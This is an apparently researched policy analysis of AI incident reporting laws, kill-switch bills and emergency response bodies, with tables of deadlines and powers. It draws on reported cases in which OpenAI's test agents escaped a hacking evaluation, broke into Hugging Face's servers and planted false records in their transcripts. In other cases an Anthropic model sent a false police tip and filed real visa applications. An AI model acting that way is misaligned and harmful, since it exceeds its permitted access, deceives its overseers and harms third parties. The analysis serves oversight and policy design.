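California, New York and the EU each require some reports of AI incidents. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
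| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that it happened | The state's new digital office, DIGIT |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
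| EU code of practice | The same, for companies that sign it | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Both American laws also require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

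The intrusion into Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The law also has an exclusion for testing, but it is somewhat narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tested hacking. Outside such a test, deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

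New York's law would probably not have applied either, had it been in force. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with a definition close to California's, so the two states cover the same few events, but New York's reporting deadline is much shorter.

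The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. The separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models already applies. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether it had to. The duty is uncertain because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and only one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on that market.

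Older American laws fill few of these gaps. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but an intrusion can seriously harm its victim without mattering to the developer's investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed, but this duty generally falls on the breached company, which in July was Hugging Face.

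The penalties are modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers count as large only if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Fifteen days from when?

The table shows when each deadline would have passed if a duty to report had applied to OpenAI in July, counting from three different moments.

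| Start of the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: responders trace a scan to the test agents | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 11 July: the intrusion begins | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI learns of the intrusion | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Counted from 20 July, that deadline is 4 August, three weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, ten days too late to help stop the intrusion. Even if the 72 hours had started when the agents broke in, they would have ended a day after the agents were gone.

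Starting the reporting clock earlier would have made more difference than shortening the deadline. If the 27 June alert had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have passed eleven days before the intrusion. An outsider reading the report might have asked why the test was still running. When Hugging Face described its unknown intruder on 16 July, somebody outside OpenAI would already have known that agents had escaped from a hacking test, and might have made the connection before OpenAI did. None of the laws covers an event like the 27 June alert, but the October guidance does.

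A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no legal reason to look harder for incidents. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic noticed this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so the company could probably have met a 15-day deadline that started at discovery.

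Reporting deadlines mainly help people learn from an incident after it is over. To contain an incident, the developer has to call the victim, and a victim that does not know who the developer is needs someone else it can call.

### How many reports are there?

The number of reports filed under these laws is not public. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local also quotes the Office of Emergency Services as saying the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

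California's system is confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Large developers also use it to send summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. These summaries may be more useful than the incident reports, because the July intrusion began during internal use. From 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised incident totals each year. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, bars it from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

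New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first annual summary is not due until 2028. Secrecy encourages companies to be frank, since a candid report could help someone sue them. But other developers may learn nothing from a report unless the recipient passes on its lessons. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry, and does not require an independent investigation.

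Most of what the public knows about AI incidents has come from companies' voluntary disclosures, victims, journalists and outside researchers. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases. Reuters reports that companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face case after OpenAI had made it public.

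Many more cases may follow. In late September, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported on a backlog that AI companies and outside researchers were examining. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, describes the backlog as episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly. Many may therefore turn out to be harmless, but someone has to find out which. At ten minutes each, reviewing 20,000 episodes would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of work. The companies will have to sort most of them before reporting, and an agency that receives the rest will have to decide which to read first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this sorting among the choices California has to make at the start.

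### Should cyber response teams do this job?

The best argument for relying on existing response teams is that victims will call them anyway. Hugging Face saw stolen credentials and strange commands on its servers, the same signs a human intruder leaves. If there were one hotline for human intruders and another for AI agents, the company would have had to guess which to call. In both cases, the immediate work is to close the entry point, revoke the credentials and rebuild the machines. Cyber teams have been doing this for decades, and a new body would need years to build the contacts they already have.

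California has more or less chosen this approach by receiving AI reports through its cybersecurity center. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the federal government to do something similar. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), written by one of the non-profit's researchers, argues that CISA should lead on AI security because it already looks after eight critical infrastructure sectors and is used to problems that cross between sectors.

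Cyber teams may also be the only ones available when an agent runs on an open-weight model. The state laws depend on the developer knowing what its model has done, and the developer of a downloaded model usually does not. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls this an urgent gap. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, the first reports would come from the owners of infected machines, as they did in 1988.

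One argument against relying on cyber teams is that some AI incidents are not intrusions. A cyber team has nothing to repair when a model files visa applications or sends the police a false tip. In the visa case, the State Department's systems worked as they should have, and the problem was the model's behavior. Investigating that behavior takes transcripts, knowledge of how the developer trained the model, and often the ability to run it again. The developer has all of these, but a cyber team normally doesn't have any of them. OpenAI's staff at first treated the Hugging Face case mainly as a security problem, which suggests that security specialists can contain such an incident and still miss its cause.

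The American teams are also poorly placed to take on more work. CISA is short of staff, and the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, a report on why a model ignored its instructions may not count as information about a cyber threat, so a developer's lawyers might advise against sending one. A former Homeland Security official also told Johnson that any attempt to choose a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

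Giving cyber teams access to AI specialists and an emergency contact at each developer seems better than opening a separate hotline. Victims would then have one number to call. But the team could have identified the agents at Hugging Face only if OpenAI had told it about the earlier escapes, and OpenAI had no clear legal duty to do so.

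## What powers and resources would a standing AI response body need?

In July 2026, a response team that could only give advice would have needed OpenAI's cooperation both to learn whose agents were inside Hugging Face and to stop them. Several proposals would give a public body more power. They differ mainly over who decides there is an emergency and how much that person must prove first.

### When has control been lost?

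A year before the intrusion, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defined loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The report divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment.

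Detection depends mostly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little independent checking. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it, and that governments track large computing resources. It found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. For containment, it recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible measures, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough once an AI system controls significant resources.

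The July case best supports the part on escalation. OpenAI detected its agents' scan on 27 June and could have stopped the test, but the people on call had no rule requiring them to. Since the report came out, California and the EU have set thresholds for reporting an incident, but most places still have no threshold for acting on one.

Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition, under which control is lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The intrusion into Hugging Face would not qualify, since OpenAI regained control within days by switching off its own machines. That definition suits planning for catastrophes, but a response body that waited for an incident to meet it would usually start too late.

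China has gone further than most countries in bringing AI incidents into emergency planning. It classes them alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services.

### Matching the measure to the severity

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict. Each class has two sets of measures, one for an AI system that works against its operators and one for accidents, such as automated systems that trigger one another.

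| Class | How far the response goes | If the system works against its operators | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, closed test environments, human approval at set points |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting off networks and computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
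| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Turning off power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Everything that OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July belongs in Class 0, and an on-call engineer can take most measures in that class. Class 1 measures require a government to have decided in advance which networks and data centres it may shut down. Class 2 measures could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for the most extreme cases, with very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

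The framework's weakness is that it matches the response to the incident's severity, which can change within minutes when software spreads. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer did, will be on only about 130 machines after a minute. Responders who judged Slammer by that number would have chosen a mild response, and nine minutes later it had reached most of its victims. Gruetzemacher does account for speed in accidents. He also describes a short period in which a capable AI system has escaped but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. A response body would need permission to act strongly during that period, when the damage may still look trivial.

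### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI named itself as the source of the intrusion, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

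These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off all its users or a particular account, and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
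- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires harm. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control under the bill as a risky action the developer did not intend, but the bill's text does not mention risk. An agent that hides a minor edit from a monitor would therefore seem to count as loss of control, and developers were already sorting through tens of thousands of odd episodes in September.

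The wording could also miss important cases because it refers to goals and says little about methods. The Anthropic model that filed 20 real visa applications was trying to complete the form it had been given. Its goal was roughly the intended one, but the way it pursued that goal caused the problem. The bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting and altering safety restrictions without permission. These would cover some agents of this kind, but it is unclear whether they would cover this one.

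If the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks that the company has complied, inspecting the site if necessary. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force while the department decides. If the department has not answered within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

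An ordinary violation would cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, the minimum for coverage, $20 million is nearly 15 days of that revenue. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

The department would act through the director of CISA, an agency that is already short of staff. CISA would have to write the rules within 90 days, receive the reports, judge whether an incident had occurred, and inspect the company afterwards. The bill provides no money for this work.

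In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which it would need to be reintroduced. He will be in a stronger position in the next Congress, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority.

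### Would the bill have covered the July intrusion?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, states that the bill addresses the problems the intrusion caused. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill does not fit the intrusion well.

Each of the four kinds of incident is covered only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a structured test of hacking ability, when they broke into Hugging Face.

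The exclusion may still have applied after the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent with administrator access to another company's servers is plainly outside one. But the bill does not set this condition for "other structured testing", a term it leaves undefined, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that ExploitGym was still a structured test even after its environment had failed.

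The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. OpenAI had never released the research model behind most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it powered only about 5% of the agents. Even a released model could fall outside the bill because of the revenue condition. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill would not cover a model released this year until the following January, because that model earned nothing last year.

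The Secretary could fix some of this. The bill requires annual updates to the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, so a new rule could include unreleased models. The bill gives no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for tests. A short amendment would be enough, such as one that ends the exclusion as soon as a system under test affects a computer or person outside the test. Ordinary red-teaming, in which developers provoke bad behavior in private, would stay exempt from reporting.

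### A judge before or after?

The US government has already taken AI models offline without a law written for the purpose. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic received the order on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models that night.

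This was a fast way to stop a model but a poor procedure. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not judge its reasons. The order also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, as Fortune (2026) reports. In a real emergency, a similar order could lock out some of the engineers who know how to repair the model.

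In a policy framework published that month, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The version it later circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, is much narrower. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and that it would first have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

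A single court in Washington would hear these cases and could initially suspend a model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators who examined the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

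Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared it with the emergency orders that courts issue over dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace dangers are ordinary in scale, while some mistakes with AI may be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue later. He also notes that under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

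| Power | Who decides | What they have to find | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | Not published | Not published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Afterwards, to the department and then an appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A very large and imminent risk | In court, before a suspension |
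| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Afterwards, in the EU's courts |

Like the American department under Lieu's bill, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can restrict a model without first getting a judge's approval. But its power to order a model off the market is a power over products, and the Commission would normally talk to the developer before using it. That power is therefore better suited to a model with a lasting fault than to agents that are in the middle of breaking into a company.

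Anthropic's draft is also slow for an incident in progress. In July the agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours. A judge can sign an order within that time if the lawyers have the papers ready, but the department would have to make a detailed case about a model whose records belong to the developer. The case would also have failed because the damage in July was far below the required $1 billion.

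A better arrangement would combine the two American proposals. The agency could order a short halt immediately, and the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few days. American courts already do something similar in private disputes, where a restraining order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days. Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for a halt order. It gives companies a deadline for going to the appeals court but doesn't give the court a deadline for deciding.

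Congress may choose neither proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft, partly because it sets standards for the evaluators. As introduced, it would override state rules on these subjects, but stricter state laws would survive under an outline that Trahan released on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing another bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes sources who considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

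### Staff, telephone numbers and logs

A response body's legal powers are of little use unless someone is on duty to use them. The intrusion and OpenAI's main alerts all came at weekends. Keeping two people on duty at all times, one to help the victim and one to call developers, takes 336 staff hours a week. That requires more than eight full-time staff, or about eleven after allowing for leave, illness and training. If each costs $300,000 a year, the total is around $3.3 million a year.

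This is small compared with the institutions in earlier sections. Germany's new cybersecurity law budgets for 264 posts at one police force. A list of on-call specialists like CERT/CC's would let a small AI team call on experts in particular models or industries.

Such a team's most valuable resource would probably be its list of contacts. For each large developer, it needs a phone number where someone with the authority to pause a test or suspend an account will answer at any hour. It needs the same for cloud providers, storage services and the companies that issue credentials. Both sides also need a way to check who is calling. The trouble the MIT group had convincing Berkeley in 1988 would be worse today, because an agent can invent identities and may be able to imitate a voice.

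In July, Hugging Face's investigators found the name of OpenAI's package server and the storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face could make little of either, but OpenAI's engineers would have recognised the server's name at once. Given that name, a response team could have asked half a dozen developers whether the server was theirs, perhaps within an hour. The team could do this without the power to shut anything down, but developers would have to answer honestly. A legal duty to reply would help, because a company that fears a lawsuit may want its lawyers to see the question first.

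The team also needs AI models for forensic work. Safety filters hindered Hugging Face and METR, so the team should arrange access in advance to hosted models with relaxed filters, and keep an open-weight model on its own machines for data it must not send to anyone. It should also have models from several developers, so that it does not have to use a model to investigate itself, as METR did.

Access to logs is harder to arrange than access to models. Lieu's bill requires a company to preserve weights and records once it receives an order, but by then routine deletion or an agent may have removed some of them. The response body should be able to ask for preservation as soon as it has a reasonable suspicion, well before it decides whether to stop anything. The logs also have to be stored where agents cannot write to them, because OpenAI's agents planted false records in some of their transcripts.

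The body needs different rules for preserving logs and for reading them. A developer's logs of an internal test contain little private information, while logs from a customer's agent may include medical files or details of a divorce. It seems reasonable to let the body preserve both kinds immediately but require a warrant or the customer's consent before it reads the customer's logs.

### What should an exercise rehearse?

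RAND's crisis exercises simulate a meeting of the US government's most senior national security officials, while CISA's two exercises in 2024 brought together working-level staff from companies and agencies. Participants in both kinds learn whom they would need to talk to, and RAND's are also good preparation for the decisions in Gruetzemacher's Classes 1 and 2.

In July, on-call engineers made the decisions that mattered, and nobody would have convened a cabinet committee over a scan of a research network. The response body could drill these engineers by telephoning every developer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, reporting a harmless agent that the developer had agreed to run, and measuring how long it takes to find the account and cancel its key. It could publish the times without naming the companies at first, then name those that did not improve.

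Drills should also include the step after containment, when the developer has to move customers from the withdrawn model to an older one. Some of those customers may be hospitals. Lieu's bill lists such a move among the measures that the rules might require.

The body would need other countries to take part, since a developer, its cloud provider and the victim may be in three different ones. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising the entire response to an AI crisis would probably take too long. It recommends preparing tools for specific situations in advance, so that governments do not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty. A small first step would be a standard form for asking a foreign cloud provider to preserve a log.

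### Who investigates afterwards?

METR has called for independent investigation of serious AI incidents, and its own work at OpenAI is a good argument for it. OpenAI set the scope of that investigation, which did not cover why the company had let the test continue. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR, but a company with more to hide could have declined.

A 2021 executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board to review major cyber incidents in the United States. The board criticised Microsoft's security culture in 2024. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

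The board had two weaknesses that an AI version should avoid. It could not compel a company to hand over evidence, and because it existed by executive order, the administration could dismiss all its members without asking Congress. Many members also had full-time jobs elsewhere, some at Microsoft's competitors, which gave them expertise but made their independence easier to question.

The usual model for a better investigative body is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Congress established it, and it has permanent staff, can subpoena evidence, and can investigate without an airline's invitation. Its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the people involved have less reason to keep quiet. An AI investigator would need all of this and the ability to run the model in question, which OpenAI did not let METR do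 with its main research model.

Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security subpoena documents and investigate. This solves the problem of access, but the department would be investigating its own decision to order a shutdown or its failure to order one. The bill also exempts companies' non-public information from disclosure laws. It requires a report to Congress after each order, but not a public account of the cause. An investigator separate from the response body would be better placed to explain a case like the failed repair of early July to the other developers.

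### False alarms and abuse

Engineers will probably object first that most alarms will be false. Suppose a response body investigates 1,000 serious-looking alerts a year, of which ten are real emergencies. Its staff correctly recognise nine of the ten and misjudge only 5% of the harmless alerts. They will still declare about 50 false emergencies, which is roughly 85% of all their declarations. If each declaration took a popular model offline, the body would do more damage than the agents, and Congress would soon close it.

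This is a strong argument against shutting down a public model because of one alert, but a weak one against pausing a test. Pausing ExploitGym on 27 June would have delayed some of OpenAI's research without inconveniencing any customers. A response body should therefore be able to request minimally disruptive, reversible steps on limited evidence, but should need much better evidence for anything that affects the public. Gruetzemacher likewise considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for his most severe class because of the harm a false alarm would do.

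A government could also misuse the power to shut down models, for example to punish a company that had criticised it or to favour a rival. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after the June order, and Hashim thinks its draft reflects that experience. Written reasons, a report to Congress and quick review by a judge would make an unjustified order harder to sustain, but they would do less to prevent threats. Mowshowitz, who wants a strong power, is especially concerned about officials threatening to use it, because a company that gives in to a private threat never goes to court. Requiring the agency to record its contacts with developers and show them to an inspector would help a little. However, companies would not be protected if the agency had no formal power, since the government found an export law it could use instead.

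### Can attackers use the switch?

A mechanism that can stop a model for hundreds of millions of people is a target. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service might trigger it to cause an outage, and a misbehaving agent might disable it. Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit breaker fail safe, so that damaging it disconnects the AI system. This protects against the agent but makes it easier for an outside attacker to cause an outage, since damaging the circuit breaker is enough. The choice should depend on what the model does. Disconnection is a good default for an internal hacking test, but not for a model that a hospital relies on, unless an older model can take over.

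The government does not need its own shutdown switch. Under Lieu's bill, the company operates the switch and the department sends it an order, so an attacker who broke into the department could at most send a false order. The company could guard against this by calling the department back on a known number and requiring two employees to approve the shutdown. It would also have to keep the controls on a system that its AI agents cannot reach. OpenAI failed to do this with the credentials for its monitoring tool.

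### Speed, and models out of reach

No agency will respond as fast as an attentive developer. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, while an AI failure could spread through connected networks in minutes. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause a suspicious test within about an hour. An official who has to consult two other departments before issuing an order would probably take longer than that.

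Developers should therefore take the first step themselves and tell the response body afterwards. The body matters when the developer does not act, either because it does not know the agents are its own, as between 13 and 20 July, or because it knows and carries on, as on 27 June. Both delays lasted days, so a body that took several hours to respond would have been fast enough to help. If an agent had done all its damage in ten minutes, that response would have been too slow, and only automatic limits inside the developer's own systems could have worked.

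Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their developers cannot shut them down. Lieu's bill applies only to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. Somani and colleagues warn that open-weight models are also harder to monitor, because users can modify them unobserved. A response body could still ask for help from the companies that control other chokepoints, such as rented machines, credentials and payments. It would need the owners' cooperation to deal with copies on private or hacked computers, or warrants like the FBI's for PlugX, which took months to carry out.
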